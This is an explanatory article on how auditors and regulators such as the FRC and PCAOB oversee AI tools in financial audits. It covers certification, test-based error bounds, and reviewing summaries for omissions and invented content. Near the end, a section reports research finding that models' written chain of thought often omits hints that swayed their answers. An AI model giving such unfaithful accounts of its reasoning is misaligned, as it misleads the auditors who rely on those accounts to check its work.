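# Human oversight of AI in auditing and financial reporting, and how concerns about it are acted on

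## Who answers for AI output in an audit

Human oversight of AI in auditing and financial reporting means directing, checking and correcting the AI tools that help prepare and audit company accounts. Regulators hold people responsible for the result, whatever tools they use. How well this protects anyone who relies on the accounts depends on whether the people responsible can find the tools' errors and whether the errors they find are then corrected.

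### The accounts and the audit

A company's staff and software record each sale, purchase, wage payment and loan in a ledger. At the end of the year, the finance department closes the ledger and compares it with bank statements and other outside records. It also estimates amounts that don't come from any transaction, such as how much of the money customers owe will never be paid, what a factory is still worth, and what a pending lawsuit may cost. It then draws up the financial statements, chiefly a balance sheet, an income statement and a cash flow statement, and the directors approve them. The company's procedures for preventing or catching errors in this process are called its internal control over financial reporting.

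Some errors get past those procedures. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's regulator of audit and corporate reporting, reviewed the reports of 248 entities in 2025/26. Fourteen companies had to restate some aspect of their accounts, and four of the restatements affected profit, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Insights From The FRC Annual Review Of Corporate Reporting* (2026). The FRC expects companies to keep effective oversight and control wherever they use AI to prepare their reports.

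Directors have an interest in how the figures look, so investors and lenders want an outsider to audit them. An independent firm gives an opinion on whether the financial statements are free of material misstatement, meaning an error or omission large or important enough to affect the decisions of the people who use them. To set a threshold for size, auditors often start from a percentage of profit. At five per cent, a common rule of thumb, a company with a profit of £20 million would have a threshold of £1 million. Auditors work out where a material misstatement is most likely and collect audit evidence there (contracts, bank confirmations, stock counts, samples of invoices) rather than redoing the bookkeeping. They then judge whether the evidence supports the figures.

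The auditor's opinion offers "reasonable assurance". *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, from the US securities regulator, the SEC, says that auditors in the United States must obtain reasonable assurance about whether the statements are free of material misstatement from fraud or error. This means a high level of assurance but not certainty, because auditors test samples, many figures are estimates about the future, and a determined fraudster can forge documents. A sound audit can therefore miss something, and the auditor answers for whether the work was good enough to reduce that risk to an acceptably low level. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) refers to this same allowance when discussing how many errors a firm may tolerate in an AI tool.

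Audit firms have traditionally done this work with large teams of junior accountants under a few senior staff, as described in The Irish Times' *AI asked 'better questions' than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness* (2026). A junior member of the engagement team, the group that carries out one audit, might trace sixty invoices to delivery notes and bank receipts and record the result in a working paper. A manager reads the paper, questions it, and sends it back if the evidence doesn't support the conclusion. The engagement partner, who leads the audit and answers for it, concentrates on the hardest judgements. On the audits of listed companies, and some others, an engagement quality reviewer evaluates the team's significant judgements before the firm issues its report. This reviewer is not part of the engagement team, as the IAASB's *ISA 220 (Revised) Definition of Engagement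 Team* makes clear.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the auditing standards that many countries adopt or adapt. Its standard on quality in a single audit, ISA 220 (Revised), lets a partner have experienced team members direct, supervise and review the work of less experienced ones, according to New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB). The IAASB's *Quality Management and Group Audits* points out that the partner keeps overall responsibility even where a large team in several countries makes it impractical for the partner to do everything in person. The XRB's *Introduction to ISA 220 (Revised)* stresses that partners must also satisfy themselves that they took enough part in the audit to have a basis for that responsibility.

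American rules are similar. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a nonprofit corporation that Congress established to oversee audits of public companies. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1000*, a partner's duty of care includes assigning work appropriately, supervising the people who do it, and determining that the team planned and performed the audit to obtain reasonable assurance.

### What AI tools do in audits

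By late 2026, auditors use AI tools at several points in this process. The oldest kind is machine learning, in which a model learns patterns from data and uses them to classify, score or detect. The standard audit example is anomaly detection, in which software checks every entry in a ledger and flags unusual ones, such as a large manual entry just before year end, for an auditor to investigate. In announcing the US launch of KPMG Clara intelligence, KPMG (2026) reports that the system analyses every transaction in selected audit areas for outliers and anomalies, and that this has cut up to three and a half weeks from the timetable on some engagements. Both claims come from the firm's own account of its product.

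Generative AI produces new content in response to a prompt. In audit, it mostly means large language models, which work with text. One of the FRC's examples is a tool that summarises a year of board minutes and points the auditor to the passages most likely to matter.

An AI agent pursues a goal over several steps, with some freedom to decide how and without a person instructing it at each step. In the KPMG system, agents analyse data about the audited company, propose preliminary risk considerations and draft the first version of the documentation. KPMG gave the system to more than 500 teams worldwide in 2026, and its US firm aims to use it on all private company audits in 2027. KPMG's UK firm has gone further in a trial, running more than 100 agents through a whole audit alongside a conventional one.

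KPMG says its agents take over routine tasks and first drafts so that auditors can spend more time on direction, supervision and review. The junior who used to prepare the working paper becomes its first reviewer. A manager who doubts a figure could once ask the person who produced it what they had looked at, but may now be asking someone who read the tool's answer and found it plausible.

### What "human in the loop" means

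Firms usually respond to this concern by saying that there is a human in the loop. The FRC defines this as a person who directs, authorises or reviews an AI system's actions or outputs while it is in use. With a tool that does one thing at a time, a person prompts each action and reviews the result as appropriate. With an agent, the person may set the initial goal, supply information, and review the work only at control points, which are defined moments when someone checks what the agent has done or decides whether it may continue. Under this definition, a specialist who writes a tool's prompts or tests it before release is not in the loop while doing that work, even though they may do more for the tool's accuracy than any user.

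The profession has used "human in the loop" much more loosely. In interviews for Accounting Today's *AI in accounting* in 2024, firms and software companies defined it differently. Aisha Tahirkheli of KPMG said that everyone in the firm serves as a human in the loop. Sergio de la Fe of RSM described a narrower process in which the direct user reads an AI tool's recommendations on compliance controls, followed by a senior on the project and then a manager, director or partner. OJ Laos of Armanino counted developers and trainers as well as users. He also thought the label had little value as a selling point because every firm claims it, and he compared it to calling a product "all natural".

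Enrico Palmerino, the founder of the bookkeeping software company Botkeeper, took "human in the loop" literally, to mean a person checking the software's output. Botkeeper's employees at first checked every recommendation its software made. Later they checked only transactions on which the software's confidence was below 99%, and by April 2024 the company had no human in the loop. In his view, Botkeeper still had human accountability, along with a long list of limits on what the software could do.

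So an entry that nobody looked at and a memo that three people read could both come with a promise of human accountability. These descriptions date from 2024, and the firms may have changed their practice since. But an audit committee that hears "human in the loop" learns very little until it also knows who looks at which output, when, and with what power to change it. The Trusted Professional's *Firms Report on Who Their ‘Humans in the Loop’ Are* quotes a definition from the Harvard Data Science Review that emphasizes this power, in which the purpose of human judgement is to control or change the outcome of a process.

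### The rule of accountability

The regulators are much firmer about who answers for the result. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), which announced its AI guidance, states that the "human auditor is always accountable". The duty falls on audit firms and on Responsible Individuals, the UK term for the people a firm authorises to sign audit reports. Mark Babington, the FRC's executive director of regulatory standards, said in November 2026 that this means auditors must be able to explain how they used a technology, challenge its outputs and stand behind the evidence, according to The Irish Times.

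In an interview for City AM's *AI will not replace auditors’ judgment, says regulator chief*, FRC chief executive Richard Moriarty said the regulator's role is "not to regulate algorithms" but to regulate the people accountable for deploying, using, controlling and assuring them. A partner therefore cannot blame the software when answering an inspector, or transfer responsibility to a vendor by buying its tool.

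Auditors also remain responsible for AI output that they share outside the audit. They may not act as advisers to the companies they audit, but an AI tool that reads a company's whole ledger will find things the company's managers would like to know. In guidance issued in November 2026, the FRC warns that passing on such insights can endanger the auditor's independence, according to *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence* (Umesh, 2026). The risk is greater when the work behind the insight was not part of the audit.

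A rule of this kind settles who is to blame and gives that person a strong reason to be careful, but it does not give them the means to see what went wrong inside a tool. Akber Datoo, chief executive of the consultancy D2 Legal Technology, argued in the business magazine Raconteur that auditors who cannot explain an AI system's decisions do not truly have oversight of the audit. A fair reply is that partners have always answered for work they could not repeat themselves, such as that of valuation specialists or teams abroad, and the profession never expected them to recheck all of it. It relied on supervision within each audit, and on firm-wide policies and checks to make sure that the people and methods a partner depends on are sound. Oversight of AI tools then depends heavily on those firm-wide policies and checks.

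One of the two standards that govern responsibility for AI output in an audit is ISQM 1, which the IAASB wrote and the UK applies in its own version. It requires a firm to run a system of quality management that gives reasonable assurance that its people carry out audits in accordance with professional standards. The FRC encourages firms to consider their use of AI as part of this quality management. It is still explaining the standard to firms, and published two papers on proportionate and effective systems in December 2026 (Umesh, 2026, *FRC issues guidance on audit quality management systems*).

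The American counterpart is QC 1000, which replaces temporary standards the PCAOB adopted in 2003. According to the PCAOB's *What Was Changed?*, a firm must set quality objectives, identify threats to them, respond to those threats, monitor the results and remedy deficiencies, and each year it must evaluate the whole system and report to the regulator. The PCAOB (2026) eased several requirements on 9 September. The SEC approved the changes on 2 November (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*), and the standard takes effect on 15 December 2026.

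### From finding an error to correcting it

Clare Walsh, director of education at the Institute of Analytics, told Raconteur in 2025 that firms had too often introduced AI with little training on how to evaluate its outputs. She said they needed rigorous governance training on human monitoring, "with clear feedback loops to report and act on any concerns". The same article cited an FRC finding that none of the six largest firms had a formal process for measuring AI's effect on audit quality.

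A feedback loop here means that a concern reaches someone who can change the tool, its rules or past work, and that the person who raised it learns the outcome. Ordinary review includes a small loop. When a junior makes a mistake, the manager sends the working paper back, and the junior corrects it and probably does better next time. With an AI tool the loop is easily broken, because the person who notices the mistake usually cannot change what produced it. In the FRC's board-minutes illustration, for example, a specialist team writes the prompts, and the auditor has to use them unchanged or consult a central technical team about altering them. Some tools do learn from their users' corrections, as Armanino's cash-flow software did.

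Suppose this tool leaves a threatened lawsuit out of its summary. Someone will catch the omission only if they read the minutes themselves or know enough about the company to notice that the lawsuit is missing. Even then, an auditor under deadline can add the lawsuit to the file by hand without reporting the error, which fixes this audit but leaves every other team with the same tool. Datoo warns that errors of this sort can spread across several audits before anyone notices.

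If someone does report a problem, the firm must work out what caused it. The model may have made a one-off error, the prompt may be at fault, the scanned minutes may have been illegible, or the auditor may have mistaken a list of highlights for a complete summary. Each cause calls for a different remedy, and until the firm knows the cause, it must decide whether other teams should keep using the tool. It must then correct the problem, which can involve changes well beyond the current audit file: to the prompt or the model, to staff instructions, and to finished audits in which the same fault may have hidden something material.

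Walsh's phrase covers reporting a concern and acting on it. To close the loop, someone must also tell the person who reported the concern what came of it. That person knows the case best and can say whether the repair works. An auditor who reported a lawsuit missing from a summary and heard nothing back does not know how far to trust the next summary, and has less reason to report the next omission.

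## Testing a tool and deciding how much human review it needs

What a firm does before its auditors use an AI tool largely determines how often the tool leaves a lawsuit out of a summary and how likely anyone is to notice. The FRC wrote its AI guidance of 30 March 2026 for the central teams that develop such tools. It was the first specific guidance on generative and agentic AI from any audit regulator, according to *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), an article from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales. The guidance deals with risks the FRC foresees, and its worked examples concern a hypothetical firm, because the FRC was not responding to failures it had found in audits (Barbour, 2026, *FRC issues new guidance to support audit firms using emerging AI technologies*).

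### What can go wrong

The FRC groups the risks to audit quality into three types. A tool may produce a deficient output, meaning one unfit for its use. Auditors may misuse a sound output. Or the firm's audit method may fall short of auditing standards even though the tool works and everyone follows the instructions.

Language models make five kinds of error. A model summarising a supply contract might invent a penalty clause (hallucination) or leave out the customer's right to return goods (omission). It might present a conditional discount as certain (distortion), or conclude from a deposit that the customer has accepted the goods (faulty reasoning). It might give the contract's length as two years on one page and three on another (inconsistency).

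Problems can also arise outside the model. Software that turns scanned pages into text can misread a figure, and small errors can grow as one component passes its work to the next. People's instructions can also lead to a deficient output. In one of the FRC's examples, a tool follows its prompt by assessing a company's internal controls one at a time and then combining the results. Nobody asked it to look for weaknesses that several controls share, so the overall assessment may be too favourable.

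An auditor can misuse a tool's output even when it is correct. For example, a tool might search contracts for leases and summarise the lease clauses it finds. An auditor who mistakes this for a summary of the whole contract may not look for other obligations that belong in the accounts. Daniel Clark, who chairs ICAEW's Technology Faculty Board, told ICAEW that he finds this risk particularly tricky, because staff need training in judgement and scepticism as well as in the software.

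An AI tool may examine every transaction in a ledger where an auditor would have tested sixty, but its result for any single transaction may be weaker evidence than an auditor's inspection of the invoice and delivery note. The FRC accepts this as long as the firm does not overstate how persuasive the results are and the audit as a whole still meets the standards. It concedes that the two approaches may be impossible to compare numerically, so the firm has to use its judgement.

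### Four kinds of safeguard

The FRC sets out four groups of safeguards against deficient outputs. The first is the design of the tool, which includes breaking a task into smaller steps, making the model cite the passage that supports each statement, and leaving arithmetic to a calculator. The second is certification, the firm's own process for testing and approving a tool for a stated use. The third is staff training and rules for use, which determine when staff may use the tool and with which prompts. The fourth is human review and oversight, in which a person checks the output before it informs an audit conclusion.

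Each group can partly substitute for another. If a tool does well in tests and trained staff use it as intended, the firm may ask for a less thorough review. If auditors write their own prompts, central tests reveal less about how the tool will perform when they use it, and the review may need to be more thorough. Fixing the prompts centrally avoids that problem but makes the tool less versatile. In the board-minutes example, the firm can tolerate more errors in testing because its auditors will still read the minutes themselves.

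How much error a firm can accept also depends on what the tool replaces. The FRC allows a higher risk of deficient outputs where the AI procedure would still leave less overall risk of a wrong audit opinion than the alternatives. Suppose 20 of a company's 2,000 sales contracts contain the same unusual refund clause, and the company has accounted for it wrongly. An auditor who picks 40 contracts at random has about a one-in-three chance of drawing at least one of the 20. A tool that reads all 2,000 contracts and has an 80% chance of recognising the clause is much more likely to find the problem. The firm loses this advantage if it assumes the tool never fails and drops other work that would have caught the problem.

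Smaller firms are less able to substitute one safeguard for another. Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics and tech, said the guidance refers often to teams of technology and methodology specialists, which smaller firms don't have. Clark wanted more guidance on working with vendors, since most AI tools in audit are features added to existing products. A small firm that can't redesign a vendor's tool or test it thoroughly has to depend more on training and review. Clark was also disappointed that the guidance had only one paragraph on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without questioning it enough.

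### How a firm certifies a tool

Under the FRC guidance, a firm certifies a tool for a particular use, so the same model might pass for summarising leases but fail for judging whether a borrower will repay a loan. The firm decides how broadly to define each use. Broader definitions mean fewer certifications but more work for each.

The certifying team looks at the tool's inputs, construction and outputs. The inputs include the model's training data, which vendors may not share; the prompts, which the team can check only if the firm writes them in advance; and any documents or databases the tool consults. To assess the construction, the team considers whether the sequence of steps suits the task and, where it can, whether the logic of each component is sound, though vendors often don't share that logic either. The FRC does not treat these gaps as a reason to reject a tool, but testing the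 outputs matters more when they exist.

Those tests may cover the cases the firm expects, edge cases, and cases aimed at known weaknesses such as overconfidence. The FRC also suggests deliberately varying the cases, because it is hard to predict where an opaque model will do badly. For a tool that reads leases, the team might include an ordinary office lease, a lease with no end date, leases from several industries, and a service agreement that only looks like a lease. Many of the results must be judged on quality rather than by counting mistakes, so the FRC suggests marking them against structured criteria.

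The guidance sets no pass mark or minimum number of tests. Each firm decides how many deficiencies it will tolerate, and how serious they may be, based on how the output will be reviewed and how auditors will use it. Konrad Bukowski-Kruszyna, audit data analytics director at RSM UK and a member of the working group that contributed to the guidance, told ICAEW that no one can guarantee the exact output needed every time because the possible inputs vary so much. That is a good reason not to demand perfection, but it means two firms can approve the same tool at very different error rates, and outsiders have no common standard for comparing them.

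Before full certification, a firm may release a tool to a few teams for feedback. The tool's training material and prompts may be unfinished, so these teams often carry out the full conventional procedure alongside the AI. The firm can then compare the two sets of results from live documents.

Approval need not last indefinitely. The FRC lists several reasons to recertify:

- an update to a component or input that materially alters the tool's performance
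- a materially different use
- performance problems that someone has observed
- a relevant change in auditing standards, regulatory guidance or the firm's own policies
- the passage of a certain amount of time.

It presents these as reasons a firm may choose to recertify, not as requirements. The point on updates is also somewhat circular, since a firm may have to test the new version to find out whether its performance has materially changed.

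In the United States, a general duty under QC 1000 will require firms to have policies and procedures that give their technology the capacity, integrity, resiliency, availability, reliability and security their audits need. PCAOB staff say in *QC 1000 Questions and Answers* (2026) that a firm may not need to address all six qualities for every tool. They expect integrity and reliability to matter most for AI tools used on audits, because auditors will make decisions using the outputs. A firm may cover a group of similar tools with one set of policies, and it can leave out technology that it doesn't use on audits or in its quality control system. None of the amendments that the PCAOB listed in September 2026 concerns technology.

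The PCAOB's *Staff Guidance* (2024) says that QC 1000 requires firms to respond to risks that have a reasonable possibility of occurring and, if they occur, of adversely affecting the firm's quality objectives. A language model's tendency to omit or invent things seems to meet this definition in most audit uses. It is then largely up to the firm to decide what testing is adequate.

### Relying on tests instead of checking each answer

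The FRC's contract-review example shows how far testing a tool can replace human review. Auditors often choose a sample of contracts by risk and test those. In the example, a hypothetical firm auditing revenue uses a tool to read the contracts and choose the ones on which the company is most likely to have recorded revenue wrongly.

The tool splits each contract into passages and labels them so that it can cite them later. A language model then follows a prewritten prompt to extract wording that may signal risk. Some signals are plain, such as a bonus, a refund or a contract length over a set limit. Others call for judgement, such as whether control passes to the customer over time, and the model evaluates each of these with a separate prompt. A calculator converts the signals into a risk score for each contract. Auditors then test in detail a sample made up of the contracts that score above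 a threshold.

The auditors consider whether the overall result fits what they know about the company, and they answer the questions that the tool escalates when the model cannot reliably determine how to treat a passage. They do not check each contract's classification, so the FRC treats the tool's performance in testing as "a good proxy" for its performance in live use.

In a hypothetical scoring system, a refund right counts for two points, a payment that depends on later sales counts for three, and a contract enters the sample if it scores above four. A contract with both terms scores five, so the auditors test it. If the model overlooks the refund right because the contract calls it a "credit on return", the score falls to three and the contract is left out of the sample. The firm could lower the threshold to catch it, but would then have to test more contracts. If the model missed both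 terms, the contract would score zero, and no useful threshold would catch it.

If the tool wrongly selects a safe contract, an auditor loses some time reading it, but if it wrongly passes over a risky one, the engagement team may never read it. The FRC wants auditors who are testing the selected contracts to watch for signs that the tool has sorted the contracts badly or that the others carry more risk than expected. This may expose a widespread fault, but it is an indirect way to find missed contracts because these tests cover only the ones the tool selected. Testing a small random sample of the low-scoring contracts would be more direct. The FRC's example allows for other procedures on revenue without specifying this one, and the FRC acknowledges that its examples leave out some safeguards a firm should consider.

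Relying on the tests in this way assumes that the test contracts resemble the live ones, and that the version in use is the one the team tested. To make the resemblance more likely, the hypothetical firm tests the tool on contracts from different sectors and with different terminology, and tells teams which audits suit it. The firm also has to assume that its specialists marked the test answers correctly, though they may have marked some wrongly where the questions required judgement.

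The escalation step depends on the model flagging contracts when its reading is uncertain. The firm tests this with some intentionally ambiguous contracts. But the FRC cautions elsewhere in the guidance that a tool can sound confident when it is wrong, and a model that confidently misreads a clause will not escalate it to a person.

### How much an error-free test can show

The FRC doesn't say how many contracts the firm should test, but statistics limits what the firm can conclude from any number of tests. Suppose the tool makes an error on a share p of contracts, and the team tests n contracts drawn at random from the kind the tool will be used on. The chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the error rate at which the team would see no errors only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

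For 300 contracts without an error, the bound is 0.99%, or about 1%. The true error rate may be far lower, but showing that it is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 tests without an error. When no errors are found, dividing three by the number of tests gives approximately the same bound.

| Test cases, all free of errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
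| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One error among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. With one error, the team would need 473 cases to support a claim of 1%.

Often, only some of the documents in a sample test the error the team is worried about. If only 30 of the 300 contracts are truly high-risk, the team has only 30 tests of whether the tool misses risky contracts. A clean result is then compatible with a tool that misses 9.5% of them, which would be 19 contracts in an audit with 200 risky ones. Similar documents also reduce the effective number of tests. If the 300 contracts come from ten companies, each with its own template, and a tool that can read one copy of a template can read them all, the team has in effect run ten tests, and a clean result is compatible with an error rate as high as 26%.

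The calculation also fails if the documents in the audit differ from the test documents. For example, a tool might make errors on 0.5% of typed contracts and 10% of scanned ones. A team that tests it on 300 typed contracts has about a one-in-five chance of seeing no errors and concluding that the error rate is below 1%. If a fifth of the contracts in the audit are scans, the tool's overall error rate there would be 2.4%. Testing more typed contracts would make the team more confident in an estimate that is wrong for that audit.

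An update to the model has a similar effect, because the 300 results came from the old version. Running the same contracts through the new version helps, provided the team has not already used them to refine its prompts. The FRC expects design and testing to inform each other, which is sensible, but a tool refined this way can end up working better on its test contracts than on others. A firm can guard against this by holding back some contracts for the final test and adding recent ones from live audits. The firm also needs to know when the model is updated, and the FRC advises firms to control whether and how updates reach their tools.

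### What the largest UK firms had in place

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) describes in detail how the six largest UK firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) certify their tools. The FRC asked the firms for information in April 2024, met each one that summer to discuss its answers, read their policies and looked at a small sample of tools. It published the results in June 2025, so they describe practice about a year earlier. The results concern automated audit tools in general. At the time, the firms used generative AI for things like chatbots and productivity aids, not to assess risks or obtain audit evidence.

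All six firms had a process for certifying tools before release and tested whether a tool worked as intended, for example by comparing its output with the expected output. Some had no formal written policy. Only two recorded a tool's limitations or restrictions on its use in their certification templates. The others told the FRC that they passed this information to users through training and guidance where relevant. That may work for widely used tools but miss users of others, because firms typically gave formal training only for global tools that they expected many audit teams to use. A limitation missing from the template is also easier to overlook when someone later proposes a new use for the tool.

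Some older tools had never been formally certified because firms introduced them before the certification process existed. Some firms exempted tools that only a few teams used and left the assessment to those teams. For tools that a firm's global network had already certified, UK practice ranged from full certification to no further testing. The FRC favoured a UK certification, which can draw on the global work while covering local matters such as data confidentiality and audit method.

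Most of the firms recertified a tool only when it changed, and generally relied on its owner to notice when a change required recertification. Two firms asked UK owners to confirm each year whether there had been significant changes or problems. One firm required recertification at least every three years. These arrangements suit software that changes only when the firm changes it. If a vendor updates a language model, an annual confirmation could come months after the tool began to behave differently.

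The firms acknowledged that their existing processes might not address the additional risks of AI, and were planning to extend those processes. The FRC urged them to do so as soon as possible because auditors were already using AI tools.

There is little public evidence of what the firms have changed since. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026), published in July, reports that some firms now use generative AI to perform audit procedures and write documentation, although the FRC observed only limited use on audits in the past year. The summary of findings on the six firms' quality management includes none under resources, the heading that covers technology. This is mildly reassuring, but it does not show whether the firms have made the changes they were planning in 2024. The FRC has announced a thematic review of how the largest firms govern, control and monitor generative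 AI in audits, but its *Audit Thematic Reviews* page does not yet list it. The latest entry there is the 2025 review of certification.

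## How an auditor checks a finished output

When a firm uses a certified tool in an audit, it already knows roughly how often the tool makes mistakes, but not which summaries will contain them. The auditor who reviews the output is responsible for finding those mistakes, and how thorough the review must be depends on the tool's test results and the stakes.

### What a competent review involves

The reviewer has to be able to recognise an error in the output. The FRC accepts that audit and accounting knowledge is enough for some outputs, while others need a specialist. Most auditors can check a summary of an office lease, but an estimate of pension obligations may need an actuary. Knowledge of the company also helps, so a senior who attended the stock count may be a better reviewer than a partner who has never visited the warehouse.

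The FRC wants the reviewer to judge whether the output suits its intended use, and whether it is complete, accurate, internally consistent and consistent with what the reviewer knows about the company. Suppose a tool has summarised an 80-page bank loan agreement for an auditor assessing whether a company can pay its debts over the next year. The reviewer would first confirm that the tool received the whole agreement and every later amendment, because otherwise the summary could describe terms that no longer apply. They would then check each statement in the summary against the agreement. For example, if the summary gives a repayment date of June 2029, they would check that the agreement gives the same date.

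Checking each statement in a summary against the source document exposes inventions and distortions but not omissions. Auditors already test for both kinds of error in sales records: they trace ledger entries back to delivery notes to find out whether recorded sales are real, and trace delivery notes to the ledger to find out whether any sales were left out. Similarly, a reviewer looking for omissions in a summary of a loan agreement has to start from the agreement and check that each important term appears in the summary. If the summary omits a clause that lets the bank demand immediate repayment when profits fall below a set level, the reviewer will notice only by reading the agreement, or by knowing that such clauses are common and looking for one.

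An auditor can also check a summary against what they know about the company. If the finance director mentioned in the autumn that the company had renegotiated its loan, but the summary doesn't include the new terms, then the summary, the documents or the finance director's account must be incomplete.

The FRC also suggests that reviewers form an independent view of some or all of the output. For an AI-generated list of risks of material misstatement, the auditor would draw up their own list. Suppose the reviewer writes down eight risks before opening the tool's list of ten, and six appear on both. The reviewer now has twelve risks to consider, and can ask why six of them are on only one list. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many risks both missed. The tool found six of the reviewer's eight risks, or 75%. If its ten risks are also 75% of all the risks, there are about 13 in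 total, so one may still be missing.

That estimate assumes that the tool and the reviewer miss risks independently, which is optimistic, since an unusual risk is easy for both to miss. The estimate fails if the reviewer reads the tool's list first and then writes down eight risks that are all on it. The calculation would then give zero missed risks, even though the reviewer had mostly copied the tool.

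### The board-minutes example

The FRC's most detailed example of a review covers a hypothetical firm's tool for summarising board minutes. Auditors read these minutes to learn about lawsuits, acquisitions, disputes with lenders and other sources of risk.

Software first splits the minutes into segments and gives each one a fixed identifier. A language model then summarises each meeting separately. Given a second prompt, it looks across all the meetings for themes that emerge only over the year, such as a customer whose late payments come up briefly in four different months. Given a third, it merges the results into a single summary. Dividing the work lets the model use more computation on each part and makes it less likely to drop or distort something.

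The firm prompts the model to follow the headings in the minutes, include a matter when unsure of its relevance, add nothing that isn't in the minutes, and cite the segments that support each part of the summary. The firm tests the tool on minutes from organisations of different sizes and sectors, and refines the prompts when early tests produce deficient outputs.

The auditor then checks the summary by reading the minutes in full. If the summary conflicts with what the auditor already knew, or affects the assessment of risk, the auditor rereads the cited segments more closely. The firm recommends that someone with an appropriate understanding of the company do this. It also trains staff not to treat the summary as a complete account of the company's year.

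An AI summary saves an auditor less time if the auditor still reads every document. The FRC gives no figure for the saving, but a hypothetical case can illustrate it. If twelve meetings have 15 pages of minutes each, reading all 180 pages at two minutes a page takes six hours with or without the tool. The tool can shorten the work of taking notes, connecting items from different meetings and writing up the important points. If that work takes three hours by hand and one hour with the tool, the total falls from nine hours to seven.

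The FRC also expects quality to improve, because the auditor can concentrate on the most relevant passages and may learn of something they would otherwise have missed. Reading the summary before the minutes makes it most useful as a guide, but it also makes the auditor's own reading a less independent check. The FRC doesn't specify in its example which the auditor should read first.

### When the full reading could be dropped

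The hypothetical firm considered building a more complex tool whose output might need only a light review. It decided that current models might not deliver the necessary quality consistently, and that a simple tool with a human reading was more efficient. The FRC published the example in March 2026 and models have improved since, so a firm might decide differently today, but it would need good evidence, particularly about omissions.

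Suppose a year's minutes contain five matters that should affect the audit, and the tool includes each of them with a probability of 98%, independently of the others. The chance that it omits at least one is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%. A firm that used the tool on 1,000 such audits would get about 96 summaries that lacked something important. To reduce the chance to 1%, the tool would have to include 99.8% of such matters. To support that rate with 95% confidence, the firm would have to test the tool on about 1,500 known matters and find no omissions.

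The firm can collect these cases from live audits while its auditors still read the minutes, as long as they report anything missing from the summary. Before letting them stop, the firm would also have to accept fewer errors at certification, control updates to the model, and make sure that other audit work would probably reveal anything the summary missed. For example, inquiries to the company's lawyers might reveal a lawsuit, but few other procedures would reveal a director's doubts about a new product. A firm could also make the change gradually by having auditors read the full minutes of the meetings closest to the year end and a few others chosen at random.

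### What citations catch

The FRC's design relies heavily on citations. A model that must attach a source to everything it includes is less likely to invent something, and the reviewer knows where to look. Because the segment identifiers exist before the model starts work, software can also reject a citation to a segment that doesn't exist. It is harder for software to check that a real segment supports the statement that cites it.

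In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Wu, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured this problem in medicine. They asked several models medical questions, split the answers into individual statements and compared each statement with the sources the model had cited. Even when GPT-4o could search the web, its sources did not support about 30% of its statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. An audit tool should do better, because GPT-4o is an old model and citing from the open web is harder than citing from a fixed set of minutes. But a reviewer still has to read each cited passage to check that it supports the statement.

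A reviewer can't find omissions by following citations, because omitted matters have none. If the minutes contain 32 important matters and the summary accurately describes 30 of them, a reviewer who only follows the citations will find all 30 statements correct and miss the other two matters.

A firm could have a second model look for gaps, since the FRC lists review by another model among its design safeguards. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava, Moore and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple version of this task by giving models a text and a copy with parts removed, then asking what was missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.6% on a measure that combines how many of the missing parts a model finds with how many of its answers are right, on texts that averaged only about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 4,000 words. The paper suggests that models struggle because their attention mechanism, which relates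 pieces of text to one another, has nothing to attend to where text is absent. Newer models may do much better, but a firm that relies on one to find omissions should test it on that specific task.

### A model's account of its reasoning

The FRC suggests that a tool could also display its chain of thought, the step-by-step working a model writes before it answers, so that auditors are less likely to misinterpret the output. The chain of thought can make an answer easier to understand, but it is weak evidence of how the model reached that answer.

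Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic showed in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that a model's account of its reasoning can omit what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and a faithful account would include the hint. In these cases, the hint appeared in 25% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accounts and 39% of DeepSeek R1's. The unfaithful accounts tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a detailed explanation is not necessarily a faithful one.

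Audit files contain many accidental hints. In one of the FRC's examples, an auditor uploads a memo from the previous year that contains outdated information about the company. If that memo concluded that a struggling customer would pay its debts, the model might produce the same conclusion this year, with a justification based only on the customer's payment history. The reviewer would see a sensible argument and no sign that the conclusion came from the old memo.

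The Anthropic researchers planted their hints deliberately, and the problem may be rarer in normal use. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2025) tested models without planted hints. They asked whether one thing was larger or earlier than another, and then asked the same question the other way round. Some models contradicted themselves by giving the same answer both times, with a plausible argument each time. The rate of contradictions ranged from 13% for GPT-4o mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. These were factual comparisons, whereas many audit questions have no clear answer. A firm can use the same technique by asking a tool whether a contract is a lease and, separately, whether it is a service agreement.

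A reviewer can still use a model's written reasoning as a list of claims to check. If the reasoning cites six invoices paid on time as evidence that a customer is reliable, the auditor can look for six bank receipts. The receipts then support the conclusion, regardless of how the model reached it.

### What auditing standards ask of the check

Auditing standards set no specific procedure for reviewing AI output, so auditors have to work out how the general duties on supervision and evidence apply to AI tools. The FRC's guidance is not a standard, but *AI related risks in audit*, from the global accountancy body ACCA, advises firms to make aligning with the guidance a compliance priority.

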